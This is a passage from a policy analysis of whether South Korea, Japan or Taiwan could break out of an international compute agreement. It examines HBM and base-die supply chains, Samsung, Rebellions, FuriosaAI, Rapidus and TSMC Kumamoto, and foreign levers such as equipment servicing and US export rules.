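If South Korea broke out and Taiwan stopped sending base chips, SK Hynix would have to stop making HBM4 once it used up its stock of them, and fall back on HBM3E. That would be tolerable for now, because HBM3E still brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use it. But SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter, and the more lines it converts to HBM4, the longer it would take to switch back.

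South Korea also depends on Taiwan. If Taiwan broke out and South Korea stopped supplying it with memory, SK Hynix would soon run out of the Taiwanese-made base dies that go under its newest memory stacks. Both industries would suffer, but South Korea's could keep making older memory while Taiwan's packaging lines sat idle.

SK Hynix has its own reasons to look for another supplier. Herald Business estimates that a TSMC base chip may cost three to four times as much as one of the memory chips above it, and SK Hynix has reportedly considered Intel for part of the next generation, HBM4E. SK Hynix said some of the reports weren't true. Intel is American, so using it would reduce the reliance on TSMC but still leave South Korea dependent on foreign suppliers.

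Samsung doesn't have this problem with standard HBM4, but it may develop it with custom HBM. Nvidia reportedly wants the base chip in its own custom version to be made on TSMC's 3 nm process, whoever makes the memory (Hardwareluxx, *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden*). *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Samsung using both TSMC and its own foundry. Samsung would still be able to make base chips, since it plans to use its own 2 nm process for HBM5, according to TrendForce. But a growing part of its output would stop if Taiwan stopped supplying base chips.

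### Samsung as a complete chipmaker

The best argument for Korean breakout capacity is that Samsung makes advanced logic, makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packages them together. Neither TSMC, which makes no HBM, nor SK Hynix, which makes no advanced logic, does all three. Samsung (2026) announced in February that it had begun mass production of HBM4 with its own DRAM and its own 4 nm base chip, and it packages the stacks itself. An HBM4 stack isn't an accelerator, but making the stack requires Samsung to produce modern logic and memory and join them precisely, at high volume, without help from Taiwan.

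The logic in an accelerator is much larger, however. A base chip covers about 1.4 square centimetres and the H100's processor about eight. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, with *D* defects per square centimetre and a chip of area *A*, the yield is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

If 90% of a factory's one-square-centimetre chips work, 43% of chips eight times that size will work, and if only 60% of the small ones work, fewer than 2% of the large ones will. Designers can raise the share of usable chips by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, as Nvidia does, or by splitting the processor into several smaller chips.

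Samsung's newest logic process, 2 nm, went into mass production in late 2025 with a processor for Samsung's own phones. Samsung doesn't publish the yield, but press estimates based on unnamed sources put it at roughly 50% to 60% around the start of 2026, and it has probably risen since. A yield of 50% to 60% is workable for a phone processor but discouraging for a large accelerator.

A breakout wouldn't need 2 nm, though. TSMC makes the H100 on a process of the same class as Samsung's 4 nm, which Samsung has had years to improve. The government could also accept yields too low for a commercial product. But it would be short of spare capacity, because about half of Samsung's 4 nm production goes to HBM4 base chips, according to DonanımHaber's *Samsung'da HBM4 alarmı*. The lines are at Pyeongtaek, in South Korea.

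Even a small share of that production would matter if Samsung had a good chip design to make with it. If Samsung used 10,000 wafers a month (a round number invented for illustration), and each had room for 60 large chips of which only a third worked, it would make 200,000 processors a month. If each processor equalled an H100 and had the memory and packaging it needed, the 10^27 FLOP run used earlier would take a little over three months from the first delivery.

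Packaging is a tighter limit than wafers. Samsung has an equivalent of CoWoS called I-Cube, but few accelerators use it. The DIGITIMES forecast for 2027 implies that Samsung, Intel and all other companies besides TSMC will together package about 300,000 high-end accelerators a month. To package 200,000 a month, Samsung would have to do two-thirds of that work. It is far below that level today, and it would face the same wait for new machines as Taiwan.

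Samsung's outside customers don't fill the gap in design. According to Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon*, Samsung's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 mentioned cloud providers, designers of AI chips, a maker of LPUs whose production was growing at 4 nm, and talks with Broadcom. Chen reads this as overflow from leading factories that are full. LPU, or language processing unit, is the American company Groq's name for a chip that runs trained language models. It keeps data in memory on the chip and isn't meant for training.

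The largest known order is from Tesla, which agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung over several years. But Samsung plans to make Tesla's next-generation AI6 chip in Taylor, Texas, where the South Korean government couldn't seize it.

Samsung also could not simply make Nvidia's chips, because a finished design is tailored to one company's manufacturing process, down to the shape of individual transistors. Even with the original files, engineers would need to rework and test the design for Samsung's process, which usually takes a year or more. In a quick breakout, Samsung could make only the designs it already manufactures.

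### Rebellions and FuriosaAI

South Korea's two leading designers of AI accelerators, which Koreans usually call neural processing units (NPUs), are FuriosaAI and Rebellions. FuriosaAI's main product is RNGD, pronounced "renegade". Rebellions, which merged with SK Telecom's chip company Sapeon in 2024, has a larger design called Rebel-Quad. The figures below are the manufacturers' own specifications, with the H100 for comparison.

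| | RNGD | Rebel-Quad | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC, 5 nm | Samsung, 4 nm | TSMC, 5 nm family |
| Memory | 48 GB HBM3 from SK Hynix | 144 GB HBM3E from Samsung | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Samsung | TSMC |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 256 | about 1,000 | about 990 |
| Main use | Running models | Running models | Training and running models |

Only RNGD's design and memory are Korean. TSMC makes the processor and packages it, so production would stop if Taiwan refused to cooperate. RNGD is also a small chip, with about a quarter of the H100's speed, because FuriosaAI designed it to use little electricity.

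It does well on that measure. In 2025 LG's AI laboratory tested RNGD on its own language model for several months, and the companies reported 2.25 times as much performance per watt as LG's GPU system. A customer's result on a useful model is better evidence than a specification sheet, but the test only measured efficiency in running a model and did not show how well RNGD could train one.

FuriosaAI said in January 2026 that it had received its first 4,000 mass-produced cards, and it was aiming for 20,000 over the year. Taiwan's packaging lines complete 4,000 accelerators in about three hours, even in the low case above. If FuriosaAI's first batch could train as efficiently as H100s, it would take about 80 years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

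Rebel-Quad matters more for a breakout because Samsung makes its logic, memory and package, so South Korea has already made all the parts of a complete accelerator. Its rated speed is about the same as an H100's, and it has more memory. It also avoids much of the yield problem by using four smaller processors instead of one large one.

There is less evidence of how well Rebel-Quad works. Rebellions demonstrated it on a 70-billion-parameter language model in 2025 and planned mass production for 2026. The company's older chip, Atom, beat comparable small chips from Nvidia and Qualcomm in 2023 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but the tests were image recognition and a small language model. These results support Rebellions' claim to be a competent designer, but they don't show that thousands of its chips could work together for months.

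Training a model takes much more memory than running it. To run a model, a chip only needs to hold the parameters, at perhaps one byte each, plus some working data. To train one, it must also store a correction for every parameter and a record of earlier corrections, and a common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total. A 70-billion-parameter model that can run on two RNGD cards or one Rebel-Quad would need 24 RNGD cards or eight Rebel-Quads for training, before counting intermediate results.

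Those chips then have to exchange their results at every step. RNGD cards do this through a server's standard expansion slots, at about a seventh of the speed of the direct links between H100s. This is fast enough for running small models, since each request needs only a few cards, but in a large training run the processors would sit idle while they waited for each other's results.

Software is probably the bigger obstacle. Both companies have software that runs finished models efficiently, but training needs software that works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, coordinates thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. Nvidia has been improving its training software for well over a decade, with most of the world's AI researchers finding its faults.

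Google's experience gives some idea of how long the change might take. Its first AI chip, in use from 2015, only ran models, and a version that could train them followed in 2017. Rebellions has less to change, because Rebel-Quad can already do the kind of arithmetic that training normally uses, which Google's first chip couldn't. But Google had far more money and engineers, and many internal users who could test the result.

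### The tenders for a national computing centre

In 2025 the Korean government in effect tested how much companies would risk on Korean-made AI chips. It sought a private partner to build and run a National AI Computing Centre, with a target for up to half of the centre's AI chips to be Korean-made by 2030. Nobody had bid when the tender closed in May, or when the government repeated it in June.

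The government then dropped the quota and opened a new tender in September. This time a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT company, made the only bid, according to *AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (한, 2026). Its members include Samsung Electronics, which manufactures Rebellions' chips, and the telecoms company KT, which has invested in Rebellions. These were the companies most likely to have both the knowledge and the motive to accept a quota of Korean chips.

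Other things besides the quota could have kept bidders away. The original terms also gave the public side 51% of the venture and a right to make the private partners buy out its stake. The government removed the buyout right and cut the public share to less than 30% when it dropped the quota. When construction began in August 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister in charge, recalled early doubts about whether AI data centres would be profitable. Still, the government had championed Korean chips and wouldn't have given up the quota unless it thought bidders objected to it.

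The centre, which the consortium plans to open in 2028, will still start with some Korean NPUs alongside GPUs. It will also have an area where designers can test new chips, and those that perform well can move into commercial service. This is a sensible way to develop an industry, but it means designers have to prove that their chips work before anyone relies on them.

The government's other choices also suggest that no Korean training chips were ready to use. In February 2026 it was distributing Nvidia GPUs to researchers while Bae promised that Korean NPUs would eventually reduce the country's reliance on them, according to The Korea Herald. It set aside 6,120 Nvidia B200s for national projects, including its contest to develop a Korean language model that doesn't depend on foreign laboratories. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that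 the government had rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for the first round. Korean training chips would have suited a project meant to make the country more independent.

### How far away a Korean training chip is

South Korea therefore meets the first premise for components, but does not yet have a product that can train frontier models. The most plausible shortcut would be to adapt Rebel-Quad, since a new design would take at least two years to reach volume production. There is no public estimate of how long the adaptation would take, but a year seems optimistic.

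Suppose the software does take a year and Samsung starts extra wafers on the first day. If the first accelerators arrive after five months and Samsung then finishes 50,000 a month, it will have 350,000 when the software is ready. Production continues during the training run, which reaches 10^27 FLOP about two and a half months later, or some 14 months after the start. If the software takes two years instead, 950,000 chips will be ready and the run will take only one more month. In both cases, most of the time goes into learning to train on the chips, so doubling Samsung's output would save little time.

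This assumes that Rebel-Quad would train models as efficiently as an H100, which a first attempt almost certainly wouldn't. It also assumes that Samsung could make 50,000 a month and that its factories would keep receiving foreign machines, parts and materials. But Rebellions could shorten the path by developing training software as an ordinary commercial project before any breakout, and a Korean government that wanted this would have every reason to pay for it. Without that work, South Korea is at least a year from a home-made accelerator that could train a frontier model, and two years or more is more plausible.

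## Japan: materials, equipment and the return to advanced chipmaking

Japan is further from meeting the first premise than South Korea. Its companies sell materials and machines to every advanced chip factory in the world, but in December 2026 no Japanese factory was mass-producing logic chips good enough for a modern accelerator. Two projects could change that around the end of the decade. To turn its strength in materials and machines into accelerators before then, Japan would have to build a factory quickly or pressure countries that already have one.

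Japanese companies sold more than half of the world's chips in the late 1980s, but their share had fallen below 10% by 2023, according to AMRO's *Japan's Strategic Comeback in the Global Chip Race* (2025). AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, blames American trade pressure, a strong yen, too little investment in logic chips for personal computers, and a slow response to the split between companies that design chips and foundries that make them. Japan's materials and equipment suppliers avoided most of these problems. The trade dispute didn't cover them, and they could sell to TSMC and Samsung as those companies grew.

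### What Japanese companies supply

AMRO estimates that Japanese companies have about half of the world market for chip materials and 30% of the market for chipmaking equipment. Their share is much higher in some products.

| Product | Main Japanese makers | Japanese share | Rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | 53% | Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
| Photoresist, all types | Shin-Etsu, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Fujifilm | 87% | United States, South Korea |
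| EUV photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu | about 90% | Few |
| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron | 91% | Few |
| EUV mask inspection | Lasertec | about 83% | United States |
| Insulating film for packages | Ajinomoto | usually put above 95% | Few |
| Package substrates | Ibiden | well below the film's | Taiwan, South Korea, Austria |

The figures for wafers and for photoresist overall come from AMRO. The EUV photoresist figure comes from the research firm QYResearch, as cited in Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. Tokyo Electron's 2025 share comes from Envalith, which summarises company results for investors. Lasertec's share comes from *EUV Mask Inspection Market*, a commercial report by Global Market Insights, and is best treated as approximate. The film figure is a common industry estimate with no clear date.

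Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. EUV photoresist is especially hard to make because each EUV photon carries a lot of energy, so a given exposure contains fewer photons. The coating has to react strongly to those few without leaving random gaps in lines a few dozen atoms wide.

A coating and developing machine spins the photoresist onto the wafer in an even layer, bakes it and passes the wafer to the lithography machine. When the wafer comes back, the same machine develops the pattern by washing away part of the coating. Factories usually connect the two machines directly, so an EUV machine is of little use without a coating and developing machine beside it.

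Mask inspection finds faults before a factory prints them thousands of times. An EUV mask is a mirror made of many thin layers. A flaw buried among them can spoil the printed pattern but is hard to see in ordinary light. Lasertec's machines inspect the mask with light of the same wavelength as the lithography machine. Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues (2023) write in *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* that this method detects every type of defect that would affect printing. They work for Lasertec, but the physical argument is sound.

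The substrate, a small, many-layered circuit board under the finished package, connects the chips' tiny contacts to the larger ones on a server board. Ajinomoto, known mainly for food seasoning, makes the film that insulates the substrate's layers from one another.

### Which of these a customer could replace

EUV photoresist is probably the hardest to replace quickly. A factory tunes its exposure, baking and etching to a particular photoresist, so switching takes months of tests even if another company can make a substitute. Customers can't store several years' supply because photoresist deteriorates. Samsung is trying to reduce a similar dependence on Hoya, the Japanese company that leads in the blank plates for EUV masks. Digital Today describes Samsung's tests of blanks from the Korean company SNS Tech, but reports that Korean products still aren't good enough for the most demanding processes.

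Wafers are easier to find outside Japan, since foreign companies make nearly half of them. Much of the equipment Japan makes is also easier to find elsewhere. Tokyo Electron has only 23% of the market for dry etching, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research above it.

Factories may also need a product less than a large market share suggests. Lasertec (2025) dates its first inspection machine for patterned EUV masks to 2019, but Samsung had announced EUV production the year before, using other ways to find defects. If Japan stopped exports, a factory could keep using the Lasertec machines or Tokyo Electron coaters it already had for some time, but it would run out of photoresist much sooner.

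### Why materials convert slowly into accelerators

Most Japanese chip materials go to factories abroad. The industry association SEMI put world spending on chip materials at $73.2 billion in 2025, and Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026) reports that factories in Japan accounted for $6.8 billion of it. Taiwan spent $21.7 billion and South Korea $11.2 billion. If Japanese companies have half the market, they sell about $37 billion a year, and factories in Japan would buy less than a fifth of that even if they bought only Japanese materials.

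If Japan broke out and kept all its photoresist at home, it would therefore have a large surplus and nothing to use it on until it built a new factory. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that TSMC would build another 3 nm factory in Taiwan and start production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC is the world's most experienced chipmaker and already runs the process in the same city, but a Japanese company would first have to develop it.

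Japan could not equip the factory by itself either, because only ASML makes EUV machines. Japan's Canon and Nikon make older kinds of lithography machine. These could be enough in principle, since TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, on a 7 nm process without EUV, and Nikon sells machines of the type such a process needs. But no Japanese company has run a 7 nm process, so this route would still take years.

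Engineers are also scarce. AMRO says that many experienced Japanese chip engineers left for Taiwan, South Korea and China and are now in their 50s.

### The 2019 restrictions on South Korea

A quicker route would be to demand accelerators from a country that can make them and threaten to withhold materials if it refuses. Japan has put pressure on a chipmaking neighbour before. In July 2019 it tightened export controls on three chemicals sold to South Korea:

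- **hydrogen fluoride**, which factories use to etch and clean wafers;
- **photoresist**, specifically the types for EUV;
- **fluorinated polyimide**, a film used in flexible screens, which has little to do with AI chips.

Japanese companies could still export, but they now needed a separate licence for each contract, which could take about 90 days to get. Previously, they had been able to ship under licences that lasted up to three years. Japan said it was worried about how South Korea controlled sensitive goods. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

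Korean chip production continued despite the restrictions. The value of South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but the decline had begun in late 2018, when memory prices collapsed. The slump made the restrictions easier to withstand, because Samsung and SK Hynix had large stocks of unsold chips and SK Hynix was already planning to cut output.

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride fairly quickly. Imports from Japan stopped in August 2019, and in 2020 they were still more than 80% below their 2018 level. Korean companies such as Soulbrain and SK Materials expanded production of the very pure hydrogen fluoride that chip factories need, and chipmakers also bought from other countries. Japanese producers lost much of this business.

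Samsung bought some EUV photoresist from a plant in Belgium, but the Japanese company JSR co-owned that plant. Japan also began to approve photoresist exports within about a month, so Samsung never had to manage without Japanese suppliers. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023. According to Digital Today, South Korea now makes more of its general-purpose materials, but its dependence on Japan grows again with each more advanced process.

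The case is good evidence that a capable customer can replace a fairly simple chemical within a year or so, but Japan never imposed a full embargo, so it is weak evidence of what one would do. A complete halt to EUV photoresist exports in 2026 would probably do far more damage than the 2019 licences did, because Taiwan and South Korea now use more EUV.

Even so, such a threat would be a poor way to get accelerators. Taiwan or South Korea would have to break the same agreement to comply, and other states would press them not to. If they refused and Japan carried out the threat, Japan would shut down the factories whose products it wanted. Japan's position in materials gives it considerable power to stop others from making chips, but for a breakout it would need a supplier willing to deliver accelerators.

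### Rapidus and the jump to 2 nm

Japan's most ambitious attempt to make its own advanced logic chips is Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and other large companies founded in 2022. Its factory is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. AMRO puts the most advanced Japanese process before the project at 40 nm, so Rapidus is trying to skip the many generations between that and 2 nm, whereas TSMC and Samsung used what they learned from each generation to develop the next.

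Rapidus is relying on foreign technology. The American company IBM developed the transistor design, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all four sides. About 100 Rapidus engineers went to work with IBM in New York State, and IBM has roughly ten engineers in Chitose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. The EUV machines come from ASML.

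Most of Rapidus's money comes from the Japanese government, which had provided 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion) by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Tech Times expects the total to exceed 3 trillion yen by the end of fiscal 2027, in March 2028 (*Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership*, 2026). Private investors have put in about 175 billion yen, roughly a fifteenth of what the government had provided by June 2026. This includes the 167.6 billion yen that Rapidus (2026) announced in February and 7.3 billion yen from its founding.

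The Japanese government has unusual control over Rapidus. It holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions, and it can convert its other shares into a voting majority if the company gets into financial trouble. If Japan wanted to break out, it could direct Rapidus more easily than Taiwan could direct TSMC, whose factories are full of American customers' orders.

But Rapidus has little to direct yet. It opened a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working 2 nm transistors that July. It was next due to complete a working block of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor, by the summer of 2026. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company was struggling with this step and might miss its 2027 date for mass production. According to Hardwareluxx's *Rapidus droht Zeitplan für 2-nm-Produktion zu verfehlen*,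 The Japan Times cited people familiar with the work as saying that Rapidus still had no working SRAM, was several months behind schedule and was struggling to control dust in its cleanrooms.

SRAM is a much harder test than a single transistor because it needs enormous numbers of nearly identical transistors. An H100's main cache alone has about 50 megabytes of SRAM, or some 400 million memory cells, usually with six transistors each. If one cell in a million failed, about 400 would be faulty. Designers add spare cells to replace faulty ones, but this only works when failures are rare.

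On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed mass production of some of its chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. It still plans to make others by March 2028. The delay affects the chips that matter for AI breakout capacity. UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Rapidus will first make small volumes of a standard type of chip for cars and robots, and will make high-performance AI chips later.

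Rapidus says the delay is due to customers now wanting more demanding chips, while Nikkei attributes it to technical difficulties. Both could be true, but the trouble with SRAM suggests that customer demands are probably not the whole explanation.

Even the new date looks optimistic for accelerators, and the first ones from Rapidus would more likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 than in 2028. Designers can't finish a chip until the foundry gives them a process design kit, the set of files that describes what its process can make. Rapidus expects to deliver the high-performance kit around 2028. After that, a large processor usually takes at least a year to design and test, and the first wafers take months more.

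It isn't clear who would order Rapidus's chips. The company says it is talking to more than 60 potential customers, but as of July 2026 none had firmly committed to buying in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that designs AI accelerators, chose Samsung in 2024 to make and package a 2 nm chip. It has since agreed to work with Rapidus too, but that agreement falls well short of an order.

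If the process works, Rapidus could become useful in a breakout at a fairly small scale. It has planned to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. It also intends to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches. *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans while eyeing factories* (Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a way to offer faster delivery. Shorter production times would help a state trying to break out quickly, though Rapidus hasn't yet shown that it can achieve them in volume.

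### TSMC's 3 nm plans in Kumamoto

TSMC is more likely to be the first to make advanced logic in Japan, because it already knows how. Its existing factory in Kumamoto, in the south, makes much older types of chip. In February 2026 the company said the factory it was building next door would make 3 nm chips, the first in Japan.

The plan has since become smaller. In April, Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) reported a planned capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. On 16 October, the Japanese government approved an initial phase of 6,000 wafers a month, with production from December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). TSMC may expand it later if Japan provides more money. The company makes its investment conditional on government support and says the pace will depend on demand, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor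 manufacturing at second Japan factory*.

The same approval lets TSMC drop the 12 nm and 16 nm chips it had planned for the existing factory, leaving 45,000 wafers a month at 22 nm and 28 nm. Chips of this kind are useful for cars and cameras but unsuitable for frontier AI. Kumamoto will therefore have almost no advanced capacity until the new factory opens.

Six thousand wafers a month is less than 2% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output at the end of 2025, but it would still be a lot for a breakout. If each wafer held 60 large processors and two-thirds of them worked, the factory would supply 240,000 working processors a month. If each matched an H100 and had the memory and packaging it needed, the processors could complete the 10^27 FLOP run just under three months after the first delivery.

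Kumamoto would also have an advantage over Rapidus in available chip designs. Companies will already have spent years designing accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin, for TSMC's 3 nm process, and a factory running the same process could make them with little or no redesign. But TSMC would have to supply the masks and detailed process settings, and a Japanese government couldn't count on that if TSMC or Taiwan opposed the breakout.

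### When Japan could make an accelerator

Logic chips from Kumamoto or Chitose would still be only one part of an accelerator. The 240,000 processors in the example would need more than a million stacks of HBM a month, and Japan has no HBM producer of its own. Micron makes DRAM in Hiroshima, in a factory it acquired when it bought Elpida, Japan's last DRAM maker, in 2013. It plans to produce HBM there from around 2028. Until production starts, Japan would have to import its HBM, mainly from South Korea.

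Packaging is also at an early stage. AMRO noted in 2025 that wafers from Kumamoto would have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rapidus is adding advanced packaging beside its pilot line. TSMC is also expanding its packaging work in Japan. Japan makes the film, many of the substrates and much of the test equipment for such a line, so it is better placed in packaging than in memory. But neither Rapidus nor TSMC has a line in Japan that packages accelerators in volume.

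If Kumamoto starts on time in December 2028, its processors could be in finished accelerators by about the middle of 2029, provided Taiwan still packages them and South Korea still sends the memory. An accelerator made entirely in Japan would also need Micron's HBM and a working packaging line. That could happen before 2030 only if everything went to plan, and the early 2030s are more likely. Even then, the EUV machines would be Dutch, and the memory technology and probably the processor design would be American.

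## How far each state depends on foreign designs, machines and protection

The second premise is that a state can keep its accelerators and continue making them even if foreign owners and suppliers object. Keeping them is easier, because nobody abroad could repossess a chip in a guarded Taiwanese warehouse without using force. Production is easier to disrupt from abroad, because the factories in all three states run on foreign machines, mostly make foreign-designed chips, and fall at least partly under American export law.

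Foreigners have four kinds of control over this production. They own most of the chips and designs, supply and service many of the machines, and sell the design software, and the US government can restrict trade in what the factories make. The table gives rough estimates, which are judgements based on the evidence below, of how soon production would suffer if foreigners used each control on the first day of a breakout.

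| Control | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stop sharing designs | 1 to 2 years | Little effect on Korean designs | Before advanced production begins |
| ASML stops parts and servicing | Gradually, within months | Gradually, within months | Within months, at Rapidus |
| American toolmakers stop parts and servicing | Several months to a year or more | Several months to a year or more | Within months, at Rapidus |
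| Design software licences end | A year or more | A year or more | Delays the first designs |
| American law blocks imported components | 1 to 3 months, when HBM runs out | Months, when SK Hynix runs out of HBM4 base chips | No accelerator production to lose yet |

### Who owns the chips

TSMC's customers own the designs and buy the wafers, so an accelerator on a Taiwanese packaging line may already appear in Nvidia's accounts. If Taiwan's government kept the chip, it would be taking foreign property. The government owns only about 6% of TSMC, and foreign investors hold most of the rest, so it would also need emergency powers or a new law to make the company cooperate.

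Nvidia could sue, but a court order in California wouldn't remove any accelerators from Taiwan. Foreign courts or governments could also seize Taiwanese assets in retaliation, and TSMC's factories in Arizona would be an obvious target. TSMC gets about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America, and losing them would ruin the company within a few years.

Losing foreign designs would take longer to matter. TSMC already has the masks and process settings for every chip in mass production, so it could keep making those chips without the customer's help, but it couldn't finish the next generation. Nvidia releases new accelerators roughly once a year, so Taiwan's output would start to become outdated after a year or two. South Korea has more control over its own Rebel-Quad, but that chip isn't ready for frontier training.

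Owners might also try to disable their chips remotely, but there is no good evidence that they can. When Chinese regulators asked Nvidia about possible back doors in 2025, the company said publicly that its chips had no kill switches. American legislators have proposed making chips verify their location, but this would only confirm a location Nvidia already knew.

### Machines and spare parts

An EUV machine needs constant upkeep. It makes light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, and debris from the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a Bloomberg report from May 2024 carried by the Bangkok Post, cites unnamed people who said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but didn't say how quickly. TSMC's own engineers do some of the routine maintenance, so the machines would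 probably keep running for weeks or months if the supply of parts stopped.

The claim that ASML can switch the machines off remotely also comes from Bloomberg's report. Two unnamed people said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do so if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown could reportedly work through the software updates ASML supplies during maintenance. It also suggests that ASML's code contains a kill switch, but this is a guess based on how much software the machines use. The Tom's Hardware headline *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* exaggerates, because Bloomberg's sources described a forced shut-off, not the destruction of the machines.

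A remote shut-off is plausible but unconfirmed, and it might fail against Taiwan's own government. TSMC would presumably want the machines to stop in an invasion, but a government planning a breakout could order the company to disconnect them and refuse updates before announcing anything.

The power to withhold parts and engineers is much better documented. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill covers new sales, spare parts and technical support for installed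 machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says it also covers software updates.

The bill isn't law yet. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported that in December 2026 Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill as a breach of Dutch sovereignty, so the United States can't take Dutch help for granted even against China. The United States would probably get more help against a state that had broken an agreement the Netherlands had also signed.

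China's experience suggests that chip factories decline slowly when they lose foreign servicing. Chinese factories lost American servicing in October 2022, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, still makes AI processors for Huawei. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped its maintenance too, though it doesn't explain the figure. Taiwan would probably have less time, because the Chinese factories have had years to prepare and use older machines without EUV, which are simpler to maintain.

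On the other hand, Taiwan would need only some of its machines. If a fraction *q* of the working machines fails for good each month, the share still working after *t* months is

$$R = (1-q)^t$$

If a tenth of Taiwan's machines failed each month (an invented figure), 28% would still work after a year. The largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025. The share of Taiwan's machines still working would take 20 months to fall to that level, or about five months if a third failed each month. AI now uses more of the capacity than it did in 2025, which shortens both periods, but engineers could lengthen them by stripping broken machines for parts. A factory also needs every type of machine, so output would depend on whichever type failed fastest.

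South Korea has a similar reserve in memory, because HBM is a small part of what its DRAM factories make. Japan has almost no reserve, and Rapidus, which is still learning to run its first EUV machines, would probably stall within months without foreign help.

### Design software

Engineers design advanced chips with software that checks whether billions of transistors will work together and whether a factory can print them. Most of this software comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States. Customers usually rent the software, and a digital key unlocks it until the licence ends.

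These keys give the US government a second way to cut off access. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, clarified that a key falls under the same controls as the software it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing licence (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). In May 2025 the United States told all three suppliers to restrict sales to China, then lifted the restrictions about five weeks later.

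A chip in mass production no longer needs design software, so Taiwan could keep making existing accelerators. Losing the software would matter more to South Korea if Rebellions had to change Rebel-Quad's circuits to make it suitable for training. In Japan, the loss could delay Rapidus's first chips, which its customers haven't finished designing. Engineers might keep using old copies of the software illegally, but these wouldn't support new manufacturing processes.

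### How American law covers a chip made abroad

Export controls normally apply to goods that leave the country that imposes them. The American foreign direct product rules go further and cover some goods that have never been in the United States. For an accelerator made in Taiwan, a lawyer would work through them like this:

1. **Start with the machine.** An American company develops the technology for an etching machine. The machine is a "direct product" of that technology even if the company builds it in Malaysia.
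2. **Go from the machine to the chip.** If the machine is essential to production, it is a "major component" of the factory, and the rules can cover chips made there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) includes testing equipment in this definition.
3. **Check the type of chip.** Each rule applies only to certain products. The one for advanced computing covers fast AI processors and, since December 2024, HBM.
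4. **Check who will receive it.** Each rule also applies only to certain countries, organisations or uses.
5. **Apply for a licence.** If the product and the recipient both match, the seller needs American permission, which the government can refuse.

The first two steps exclude very little. Qualifying American tools are so common in chip factories that the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes every integrated circuit has passed through at least one.

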